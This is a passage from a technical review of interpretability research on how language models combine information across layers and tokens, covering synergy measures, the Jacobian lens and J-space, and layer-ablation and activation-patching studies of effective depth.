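Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of analysis to models solving GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. In the first version of the paper, they placed the synergistic heads of Qwen3-8B in layers 11 to 23 of 36 (roughly 31% to 64% of depth). In that version, they also claimed that this organization appears in a "physical phase transition" as tasks get harder, and compared this with the way the brain saves energy. Synergistic and redundant heads were mixed together on an easy set of science questions and formed two separate clusters on a harder set.

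The May 2026 revision drops both the phase transition and the comparison with the brain, and describes its claims as purely computational. It also discloses that the decomposition used only ten GSM8K questions. This leaves little reason to believe that a synergistic core switches on at some level of difficulty.

The middle-layer result holds only in a broader, less tidy form. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the synergistic region lies in the early-to-middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, synergistic and redundant heads alternate through the intermediate layers, and in Gemma 3 12B the pattern is broad and noisy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B peaks early because it has fewer layers, but it has 36, the same as Qwen3-8B, so the number of layers can't explain a difference between those two.

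The follow-up study also fills a gap in the original by measuring the norm of each layer's MLP output, alone and combined with attention. The combined measure usually showed the interior region more clearly, so attention and MLPs may produce the pattern together. But this measure still relies on norms, pairs and the minimum rule, so agreement between the two studies doesn't rule out a shared error.

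Two other tests by Zhang and colleagues are more useful for that reason. In the first, they built sequences that follow the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe on one vocabulary to recognize the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The probe worked best in interior layers. This result doesn't depend on ΦID, but it shows only that the pattern is readable there. In the second test, they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B. GSM8K accuracy fell most when they removed synergistic heads first, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they removed redundant heads first. They didn't remove any heads from the first and last layers, so damage to input and output processing can't explain the whole difference.

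Riedl and Rosas argued for this approach in October 2026, proposing that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This would make claims of emergence testable. The synergistic core is one of their main examples, but Rosas is also an author of the original study, so their favourable account of it is not an independent assessment.

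The original study doesn't quite meet Riedl and Rosas's criterion, because its target is the next state of two heads' norms rather than whether the answer is right. That target corresponds to a weaker test in their paper, for the *capacity* to support emergence. The study connects the heads to performance through its interventions instead. Riedl and Rosas also caution that synergy in a system's behavior need not imply a mechanism that combines many parts, and that correlations alone don't justify a causal interpretation.

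Riedl and Rosas offer a better way to study difficulty than comparing an easy set of questions with a hard one. They conjecture that models fail on some questions people find easy because the answer depends on facts taken jointly. One such question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking seems sensible given the distance alone, but combining the distance with the purpose of the trip shows that the car has to come along. To test the conjecture, they propose scoring tasks by how much synergy their facts have about the answer, then checking whether accuracy falls as that score rises among tasks that people rate as equally difficult.

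A second conjecture, from Riedl and Rosas, is that reasoning models will show less synergy per forward pass than the base models they come from. Each pass has a limited number of steps, but a model that writes out its reasoning can spread the work of combining facts over many passes. Ranks discard the overall level of synergy, so testing this would require a measure that keeps that level and corrects for differences in total information.

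## Reading intermediate concepts in the middle layers

Synergy scores depend only on the length of each head's output vector, so they can't show which concepts a layer holds. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a way to read those concepts, called the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens. The lens produced the "spider" readout in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and is the main basis for placing broadcast between roughly 38% and 92% of that model's depth, so the reliability of that range depends on how the lens works.

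### From a vector to a list of words

Suppose we nudge the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vectors at that position and at later ones. For a small enough nudge, the change is proportional to it, and a matrix called the *Jacobian* gives the conversion. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix. With $z_{t'}$ for the final vector at position $t'$ and $p$ for a passage of text, the average is

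$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\operatorname{mean}}\; \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The average runs over starting positions, over the positions that follow them, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training data. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last steps, a rescaling and the unembedding $W_U$:

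$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each token has a direction at each layer called its *J-lens vector*, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$.

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts removes effects that are specific to one prompt. In the spider sentence, strengthening "spider" should raise the score of "8", so a Jacobian from that sentence alone would link the spider direction to "8". Across many other texts, strengthening "spider" more often raises the score of "spider" itself, so the averaged Jacobian links the direction to that word.

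The *logit lens*, one of two older readouts, applies the unembedding directly, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. It assumes that every layer uses the same direction for the same word, which is roughly true near the output and less so earlier. The other, the *tuned lens*, uses a map trained at each layer to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate concepts. On a two-hop question with "Mars" as the bridge entity and "red" as the answer, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but in the first 58% of the layers it gives meaningless fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% onward.

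*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why the tuned lens picks up results that later layers have yet to compute. The lens is a map fitted to the model's output, so it captures whatever usually accompanies a concept. A Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to set off the later computation.

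The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. But it was the best at recovering known intermediate concepts on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried. On two-hop questions, zeroing its directions also disturbed the output about twice as much as zeroing the other lenses' directions. Nanda points out that most of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Variants that count only effects on the current token do just slightly better than the logit lens.

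The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest.

### How much J-space holds

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough mixture of J-lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space by limiting the number of vectors in the mixture. An activation lies in J-space if

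$$h = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Any other activation has a *J-space component*, the nearest point of this form, and a remainder. The J-space component accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations, so most of what a layer represents lies elsewhere.

The median count is about 25 vectors in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the layers. Each count is the number of vectors that can be added, one at a time, before the next one improves the fit no more than a random direction would.

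Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Claude read lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present at any comma across the whole middle band, and only one or two at a single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words Claude hadn't reached yet. The model seems to represent the category, which the lens displays as many separate words.

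Dehaene and Naccache were initially surprised that the count was as high as 25, because human working memory holds three or four items. They take the list experiments as evidence that J-space contains only a few coherent ideas. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study AI consciousness, warn in their commentary that the count could also be too low, since it leaves out concepts without a single-token name.

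Computation appears to need more of this capacity than storage does. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a sentence while thinking about two things at once. When both were simple concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, one was readable at 46% of the tokens where the other was, close to the 53% expected by chance. When one was the answer to $3^2-2$, this overlap was 9%, compared with 29% expected by chance. The arithmetic answer also became readable less often, in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

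### Where the band begins and ends

To find the layers where this content appears, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how similar each layer's J-lens vectors are to one another, then checked which layers have matching patterns of similarity. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle and a short end. Four other measures also change near the boundaries between these blocks.

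| Measure | First third | Middle | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How far a few tokens stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top token stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors fill | Small | Large | Larger still |

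By these measures, the workspace band runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In this band, the lens shows concepts that last for several tokens and are neither the current word nor the next one. After this band, the lens mostly shows the word the model is about to output.

The edges are approximate. With 25 sampled layers, neighbouring samples are about four points apart, so a change that takes several layers can look like a single step. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the transition look sharper than it is, and that it is more gradual in some models. They also chose the upper edge after seeing the results, without a principled rule for separating intermediate concepts from preparation for output.

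The lower edge has a more serious problem because all five measures use the lens and could all be wrong together. One average matrix may be a poor summary of the many layers between an early layer and the output. If so, the first third of the model would look empty even if it held concepts that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Biran and colleagues, using a different readout, found bridge entities in LLaMA 2 13B at about 19% of depth. This shows that intermediate concepts can become readable well before 38%, though it doesn't establish that they do in Claude.

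### Blending two countries

A better check on the lower edge is one that doesn't need the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a blend of two countries' embeddings,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 (all country B) to 1 (all country A). At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its pure-B value towards its pure-A value:

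$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}.$$

In early layers, this share roughly follows the blend, so a 30% mixture gives a share of around 0.3. From about 38% of depth, the share stays near 0 or 1 and switches abruptly at some threshold, so the model now represents one country instead of a blend.

This is the best evidence that something in the model itself changes near the start of the band, but the commitment builds up over many layers. The range of $\alpha$ over which the share goes from 10% to 90% shrinks most steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth, so 38% is near the end of the steepest part. With the most ambiguous blends, the J-space component splits clearly into two groups only about halfway through the model, and the rest of the activation does so even later.

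The experiment also tests only one kind of operation, choosing between two readings of a single token. The spider question requires the model to combine facts from several tokens, which may happen in a different layer from the one where the model settles on a reading.

Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test like this. In their theory, information enters the brain's workspace through *ignition*, a sudden all-or-none amplification. They welcome the result but list ignition among the things not yet fully demonstrated.

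### Changing an intermediate step

Swapping "spider" for "ant" takes a short calculation. Let $v_s$ and $v_a$ be the two J-lens vectors, and let $c_s$ and $c_a$ be the amounts of each in the activation. Exchanging the two amounts gives

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_a)(v_a - v_s),$$

which leaves everything outside those two directions alone. On 50 two-hop questions, swapping the bridge entity for a random alternative made the matching new answer the model's top prediction in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

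Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the bridge entities, spider and ant, takes effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, "8" and "6". If the spider vector simply contained some "8" and the ant vector some "6", the bridge swap would just be a weak answer swap, and both should work at the same depth. Nanda thinks the difference in depth also makes it unlikely that the model gets Paris by adding a general "Frenchness" to "capital city", without taking two steps. However, on some questions in an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, the two swaps worked about equally well.

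Gurnee and colleagues also built directions for the bridge entities without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same entity. The J-space component of such a direction typically explains only 10–15% of its variance, but swapping that component alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping only the rest of the direction changed the answer in 28%. This dropped to 6% when they held the entity's J-space component at its original value, so most of the effect of swapping the rest also passes through J-space.

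Arithmetic shows how later layers combine an intermediate result with other information. Given $(4+17)\times 2+7$, Opus 4.5 has 21 as its top lens reading at about 71% of depth, 42 roughly eight points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching each value works at the depths where the lens shows it. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 changed the answer to 70, which is $63+7$, and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is $63\times 2+7$. The later layers evidently applied the remaining steps to the patched number.

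For the first addition, by contrast, swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, although the model clearly used both numbers. It seems to add them outside J-space and then put the sum there. A concept can therefore become readable at a later layer than the one where the model combined the inputs that produce it. We also can't use the start of the band to locate a particular calculation, since this one produces its first readable result about halfway through the band.

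Nanda finds these interventions the most convincing part of the work, and has replicated its core claims on Qwen3.6-27B. Readable, causally important intermediate concepts are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic's models.

### What the model can do without J-space

If all integration went through J-space, removing it should severely impair the model. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any token among the intact model's top ten predictions, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from outputting its answer.

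Over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies and trivia recall fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. But the model could still classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence is grammatical, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which makes sense if the written steps replace some of what J-space would otherwise hold.

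Another experiment shows the same division within a single passage. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish text and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable in both tasks, so even a concept that is readable in the workspace band may play no part in what the model is doing.

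Sometimes the lens doesn't show information a model is using until the model is asked for it. To break lines at the right width, a model has to track how many characters it has written, which means combining information from many tokens. While Claude continued such a passage, the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where Claude broke its lines. Tracking the count therefore involves token mixing, and probably joint computation too, that wouldn't appear in J-space at all.

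J-space appears to matter most when the model has to use a result in a way that the prompt specifies. Dehaene and Naccache mention preliminary results suggesting that it may also matter when the model has to use information from distant tokens. In sequences where the first word determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", removing J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.

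Its role also changes within the band. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that imply a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They removed the concept's vector and asked Claude to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing "France" between 38% and 54% of depth left the model able to say "France", but made it about five times as likely to say it when asked for a different country. Removing it between 75% and 92% made "France" less likely under both instructions. The early part of the band seems to make the concept available for decisions about what to say, while the later part seems closer to producing the word.

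### Which components read and relay it

The swap of France for China was part of a larger test of broadcast, in which Gurnee and colleagues used sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Broad reuse is therefore well established for countries, but not for every kind of concept. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

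The weights offer a second kind of evidence. For a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$, the researchers fed $v$ into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of the output with what a typical random direction $u$ produces:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_u \lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\rVert}.$$

J-lens vectors have a gain of about 1 before the band and roughly 10 within it, while the directions that individual MLP neurons write have a gain near 1 throughout. Gurnee and colleagues call the measure a first approximation. Real inputs contain many directions at once, so an MLP might amplify a concept by a different amount in an actual prompt.

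To study how the model broadcasts information to other tokens, the researchers scored each attention head on how strongly it passes on J-lens vectors and how well it keeps them distinct, then selected the top 1% of heads in the band. These *broadcast heads* lie mostly in the first half of the band, between about 38% and 65% of the model's depth. MLP neurons show a similar order, with input weights aligning most strongly with J-space early in the band and output weights later.

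Removing the broadcast heads affected J-space much more than ordinary predictions. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's next-token prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% after removing random heads. In another test, the researchers inserted a concept while the model read a message and asked the model whether it had noticed an inserted thought. Removing the broadcast heads lowered the model's rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower it. These heads therefore carry concepts that the model uses at later positions.

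Butlin and colleagues question whether this evidence shows a single workspace. The heads' scores are averages, so each head might relay only part of J-space. Different concepts could also reach later circuits by unrelated routes and share little except the ability to affect what the model says. The middle layers would then contain many accessible representations but no single place that brings them together. Nanda is also unconvinced by some of the structural claims and suspects that certain results have other explanations or won't carry over to other models. The replication on Qwen3.6-27B doesn't confirm the edges of the band or the concentration of heads in its first half.

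### What the average leaves out

There is another reason for caution about the structural results: the lens selects influential directions in the first place. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what else it selects. They show that the strength of the lens's response to a direction $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

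Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final layer. The second factor, $\rho_\tau$, is the fraction of this effect that remains after averaging over later tokens, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction of the remainder that is left after also averaging over contexts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose one direction raises an output by 1 at the next token, lowers it by 1 at the token after that, and keeps alternating, while another raises it by a steady 0.3. The first has the larger effect at every token, but its effects average to zero, so the lens responds only to the second. A document's topic behaves more like the steady direction, and parts of speech, which change from word to word, behave more like the alternating one.

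This affects how to interpret several earlier results. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens shows concepts that persist across tokens and that J-space contains little syntax, but a lens that averages over tokens would favour persistent concepts over syntax. The small share of variance is also unsurprising, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction's strength in the lens need not be related to how much variance it explains. Large MLP gains are also easier to get when the directions come from a search for large effects. The swap results still hold, because the swaps change the model's answers regardless of why those directions were chosen.

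The theory also suggests how the lens could miss content in early layers. An early activation's effects pass through more layers, so they may well vary more between contexts, and averaging would then cancel more of them. Ostrow and colleagues don't test this. They measured the three factors in four open models, but only at a layer halfway through each, where the lens's leading directions were indeed steadier and more consistent than random ones. They also trained two-layer transformers to track three hidden quantities that changed at different speeds. As predicted, the lens ranked the slowest first in nearly every case.

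A modified lens could help settle what the first third contains. Ostrow and colleagues multiply the effect at a distance of $\tau$ tokens by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. Setting $\omega$ to zero gives the ordinary average, which weights all later tokens equally, and other values pick out content that changes faster. So far they have shown this selectivity only in the small models. If a nonzero $\omega$ revealed usable concepts in Claude's early layers, the band's lower edge would be where it is partly because the original lens misses faster-changing content.

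## Evidence from removing layers and swapping activations

A lens can miss information that a layer stores in a form the lens can't decode. Ablation and patching avoid this problem because they don't require decoding the layer's activations. Most ablation and patching experiments test token mixing.

### When tokens stop depending on earlier ones

To find out which layers supply information to later tokens, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten grade-school maths problems. They skipped the layer only at positions up to a cut-off, then looked at the tokens after it. With $h_l$ for the residual stream in the intact run and $\bar h_l$ for the stream in the altered one, the effect on a later layer $l$ is

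$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert},$$

the relative change in what that layer writes. They kept the largest value over positions and prompts, so that a layer the model needs only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half clearly affected later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on them, apart from a few layers at the very top. But when the researchers skipped second-half layers at every position, including the one making the prediction, the output changed about as much as it did for earlier layers, while the other layers' writes changed little. The later layers seem to make many separate adjustments to the next-word probabilities that few other layers build on.

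This experiment shows where earlier tokens *write* the information that later tokens use, but not when the later tokens *read* it. A result written at layer 20 stays in the residual stream, so attention at layer 70 could still fetch it. To test when tokens are read, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector at a given layer with an average vector, which erases that token's information from that layer up. In a simple arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the Llama models and hardly at all afterwards. The Qwen 3 models kept using their tokens through more of their layers. This evidence is more limited than that from the first experiment because it comes from individual prompts.

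One of those models, Qwen 3 32B, is an exception, so the "first half" rule does not hold for all transformers. The early layers of this 64-layer model seem to accumulate information without building on one another's results from previous tokens. Integration across tokens appears to start only around layer 40, or 63% of depth, and a single layer moves most of the accumulated features to later tokens at once.

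Earlier work had found much the same division in smaller models. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the vectors of every token except the current one in 32-layer models. They either froze the earlier tokens at layer $k$, so that all higher layers attended to the same layer-$k$ vectors, or replaced those vectors with random ones of the same length. On questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", freezing the vectors for the top half of the network did no harm, and neither did randomizing them in the top 30%. When they replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France", the models answered "Paris" if the swap was made below about two-thirds of the network's depth, but still answered "Rome" if it was made above that.

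Most of these models went from near-chance to good accuracy at a fairly definite layer, but that layer ranged from 8 to 25 depending on the model and the manipulation. The task also mattered. When Mistral-7B had to find an answer in a paragraph, freezing reduced its accuracy unless the freezing started at layer 30 or later.

Experiments on arithmetic separate writing from reading most clearly. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave one-digit sums to Llemma-7B, a model trained for maths. Freezing the earlier tokens from layer 16 onwards did no harm, so by then the model had finished processing the digits. But noise in those tokens was harmless only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance, so the last token was apparently still reading the digits near the top of the network. The attention result alone would be weak evidence, because skipping attention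 also removes anything else those heads contribute, but the noise result supports the same conclusion.

Because writing ends early, engineers now skip some of the later layers' computation on long prompts. *Probe and Skip* (2026) reports that stopping attention updates in deep layers for almost all prompt tokens has little impact. But two other methods that skip upper layers for prompt tokens, SwiftKV and POP, lose quality once they skip more than half the layers, according to *RidgeFill* (2026).

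Patching can also follow one piece of information from token to token. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) did this for rhyming couplets, in which the last word of the first line determines the rhyme of the second. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, changing the activation at that last word strongly affected the rhyme until about layer 30. That effect then dropped sharply, and changing the activation at the line break began to affect the rhyme instead. At layer 33, this produced the other rhyme in 63% of cases (confidence interval 48% to 78%). Other models relied on the last word throughout. Even when a model gathers information at one convenient position, it may do so about halfway through its layers, well after the broad mixing in the early layers.

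### Four overlapping stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Performance collapsed when they intervened on the first layer or, in Pythia, swapped the last two. When they intervened on the layers in between, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

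From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

- *Detokenization* combines nearby tokens into units such as a long word or a person's full name.
- *Feature engineering* builds up more abstract features from the context, with little progress towards a prediction.
- *Prediction ensembling* starts about halfway up, where many neurons together turn those features into candidate next words.
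- *Residual sharpening* removes leftover features and adjusts confidence in the last few layers.

Integration, whether it means token mixing or joint computation, would happen mainly in the first two stages. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between the stages as fuzzy and warn that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

Part of their evidence is that attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth. Csordás and colleagues object that this could equally mean that later heads look further back. Their own layer-skipping experiments avoid this ambiguity because they measure how removing a layer's contribution affects later tokens.

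A model can still answer correctly after losing a layer that does important work. If two layers can each supply "spider", removing either one leaves the answer intact, although the model always needs at least one of them. Next-token accuracy can also stay high after a layer is removed, because many words are easy to predict. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) pruned layers and scored the results in several ways. Shallow layers mattered most when the score was the likelihood of given text, whereas reasoning and open-ended generation also needed the middle and deep layers. A layer that seems unnecessary on ordinary text may still be essential for a two-hop question.

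### Do harder questions use more layers?

If each hop had to wait for the one before it, longer chains should push the work into later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on the processing or predictions of later tokens. The experiments compared multi-hop questions with different numbers of hops, and competition maths problems at different difficulty levels, using 20 examples of each kind. The score stayed flat as the number of hops or the difficulty increased. In the arithmetic examples, the numbers for later steps also didn't stay important until later layers than the numbers for earlier steps.

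Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion for Qwen2.5 models. They looked for the layer at which the network's updates to the residual stream switch, on average, from erasing features to strengthening them. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, this was layer 43 on common-sense sentence completion and layer 46 on both grade-school maths and a hard high-school contest.

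Those figures depend more on the measure than on the task. A second measure, the layer at which the logit lens's top five words begin to overlap with the final ones, puts the same model's effective depth at layers 59 to 61. A third gave layers 20, 1 and 24 on the three tasks in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so they could easily miss a shift of a few layers as tasks get harder.

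Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose a task that makes such a shift easier to see. They generated short family stories with two to ten relationships to combine. In one two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Every answer is a single token, so the model chooses it within one forward pass.

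They first applied the logit lens at the last position. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer however long the story was. In the largest models of several families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

The second experiment used patching. The researchers changed one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and kept only cases in which the model's answer changed. They then ran the changed story with one activation copied from the original. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the original answer minus that of the new answer. The *recovery* is

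$$R = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}}-\Delta_{\text{changed}}}\right\}.$$

The patching score is 1 if the patch fully restores the original preference and 0 if it has no effect. Patching the changed word works in early layers, before its information has moved elsewhere, while patching the last token works in late layers, after the information has arrived there. In the layers between, both patches may work poorly because the information is spread over other tokens.

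In longer stories, recovery at the changed word generally occurred at an earlier layer, so the word's information moved to other tokens sooner. Curth and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generally use more layers to integrate information across tokens as chains get longer. But in stories made up only of siblings, the information also reached the last token earlier on average, so mixing started sooner without necessarily taking longer. In stories with more varied relationships, the information left the changed word earlier but didn't reach the last token earlier. GPT-2 Large showed neither pattern and instead finished integrating later.

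Each setting had at most 30 stories. Longer chains also make longer prompts, so more tokens follow a relationship near the start and could take up its information. Some of the earlier mixing might come from length alone. Padding the short stories with irrelevant sentences would test this, but the stories were designed to contain no distracting facts.

The studies' different measures explain some of the conflict between these results. The choice of models doesn't, since Llama 3.1 8B had a flat depth score in one study and a delay on longer chains in the other. Suppose a short chain uses layers 10 to 20 equally and a long one uses layers 5 to 25 equally. The long chain uses 21 layers and the short one 11, yet both have a depth score of 15. If mixing only starts earlier, the score could fall. Hu and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens of an answer, most of which may need no reasoning,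 whereas Curth and colleagues looked at the one token that does.

The tasks also differ in where the facts come from. Multi-hop trivia mostly requires recalling facts learned in training, whereas the family stories supply every fact in the prompt. Longer stories therefore require more token mixing, while longer trivia questions mainly require more recall.

A modest disagreement remains. Csordás and colleagues wrote of a complete lack of evidence for computation that adapts to the problem, and the results on the family stories now provide some. But a delay of several layers between two-hop and ten-hop problems is far from a fixed number of layers per hop. An earlier start to mixing also doesn't show that each hop happens only after the previous one. Models could be combining several relationships in parallel, as in the doubling method, or guessing from a few of them.

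Fine-tuning can make the use of depth more adaptive. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. When they updated all the weights, the models spread mixing over a much larger share of their layers, and accuracy on longer chains rose at later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in their training. When the researchers used LoRA to make small, restricted updates to only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and coped with the longer chains. The logit lens showed little adaptation in these models, but patching showed that they started mixing earlier and finished later for longer chains.

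Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps, and used more layers overall when they didn't have to predict the wording of the questions. But fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on similar problems barely changed how it used its depth. General language modelling may need certain layers for other tasks, leaving fewer for long chains of steps.

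### What layers produce only together

Kim and Lim's quantity $\delta_{ij}$ shows whether layers build on one another at a single position, unlike experiments that follow information between tokens. Its derivation shows how to extend it to more than two layers.

As before, $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ writes. Write $F^S(h)$ for the result of running only the layers in a set $S$, in their usual order, and letting $h$ pass unchanged through the rest. For layers $i$ and $j$, with $i$ first, there are four cases:

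$$\begin{aligned}
F^{\emptyset}(h) &= h,\\
F^{\{i\}}(h) &= h+g_i(h),\\
F^{\{j\}}(h) &= h+g_j(h),\\
F^{\{i,j\}}(h) &= h+g_i(h)+g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

To isolate what needs both layers, take the last result, subtract the two single-layer results, and add back $h$, which has then gone once too often:

$$F^{\{i,j\}}-F^{\{i\}}-F^{\{j\}}+F^{\emptyset} = g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)-g_j(h) = \delta_{ij}(h).$$

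A case with plain numbers makes this concrete. Let $h=1$, let the first layer add $h$, and let the second add $h^2$. The first layer alone gives $1+1=2$, and so does the second alone. With both, the first layer produces 2 and the second adds $2^2$, for a total of 6. The joint component is

$$6-2-2+1=3.$$

The second layer writes 4 when the first is present and 1 when it is absent, and the difference is the same 3.

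For three layers, the calculation starts from the result with all three, subtracts the results for each pair, adds back those for each single layer, and subtracts the original input. The general formula for a set $T$ of layers alternates signs in the same way:

$$U_T(h)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}F^S(h).$$

This is the connected component. To compare layers whose writes differ in size, Kim and Lim divide the component's length by the length of what the last layer in the group writes when all the others are present. In the numerical case, this ratio is $3/4$. The ratio can exceed 1 because the component is built from several hypothetical runs that can differ widely, so it isn't a share of the layer's output.

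They measured groups of two to six adjacent layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, on text from Wikipedia. For every model and group size, the ratio was higher at the end of training than at the start, and it rose most for larger groups. In Pythia-410M, it rose from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs and from 0.02 to 0.98 for groups of six. For OLMo and Amber, the starting measurement comes from the first released checkpoint, which was already partly trained.

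A large component could have no effect on the output, so Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream and let the remaining layers run. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. They measured the damage using *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives the results for groups of six layers.

| Model | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | Perplexity after deleting the component | Perplexity after deleting a random vector |
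|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.02 | 0.98 | 19.8× | 9.4× |
| Pythia-1B | 0.06 | 1.38 | 52.9× | 11.9× |
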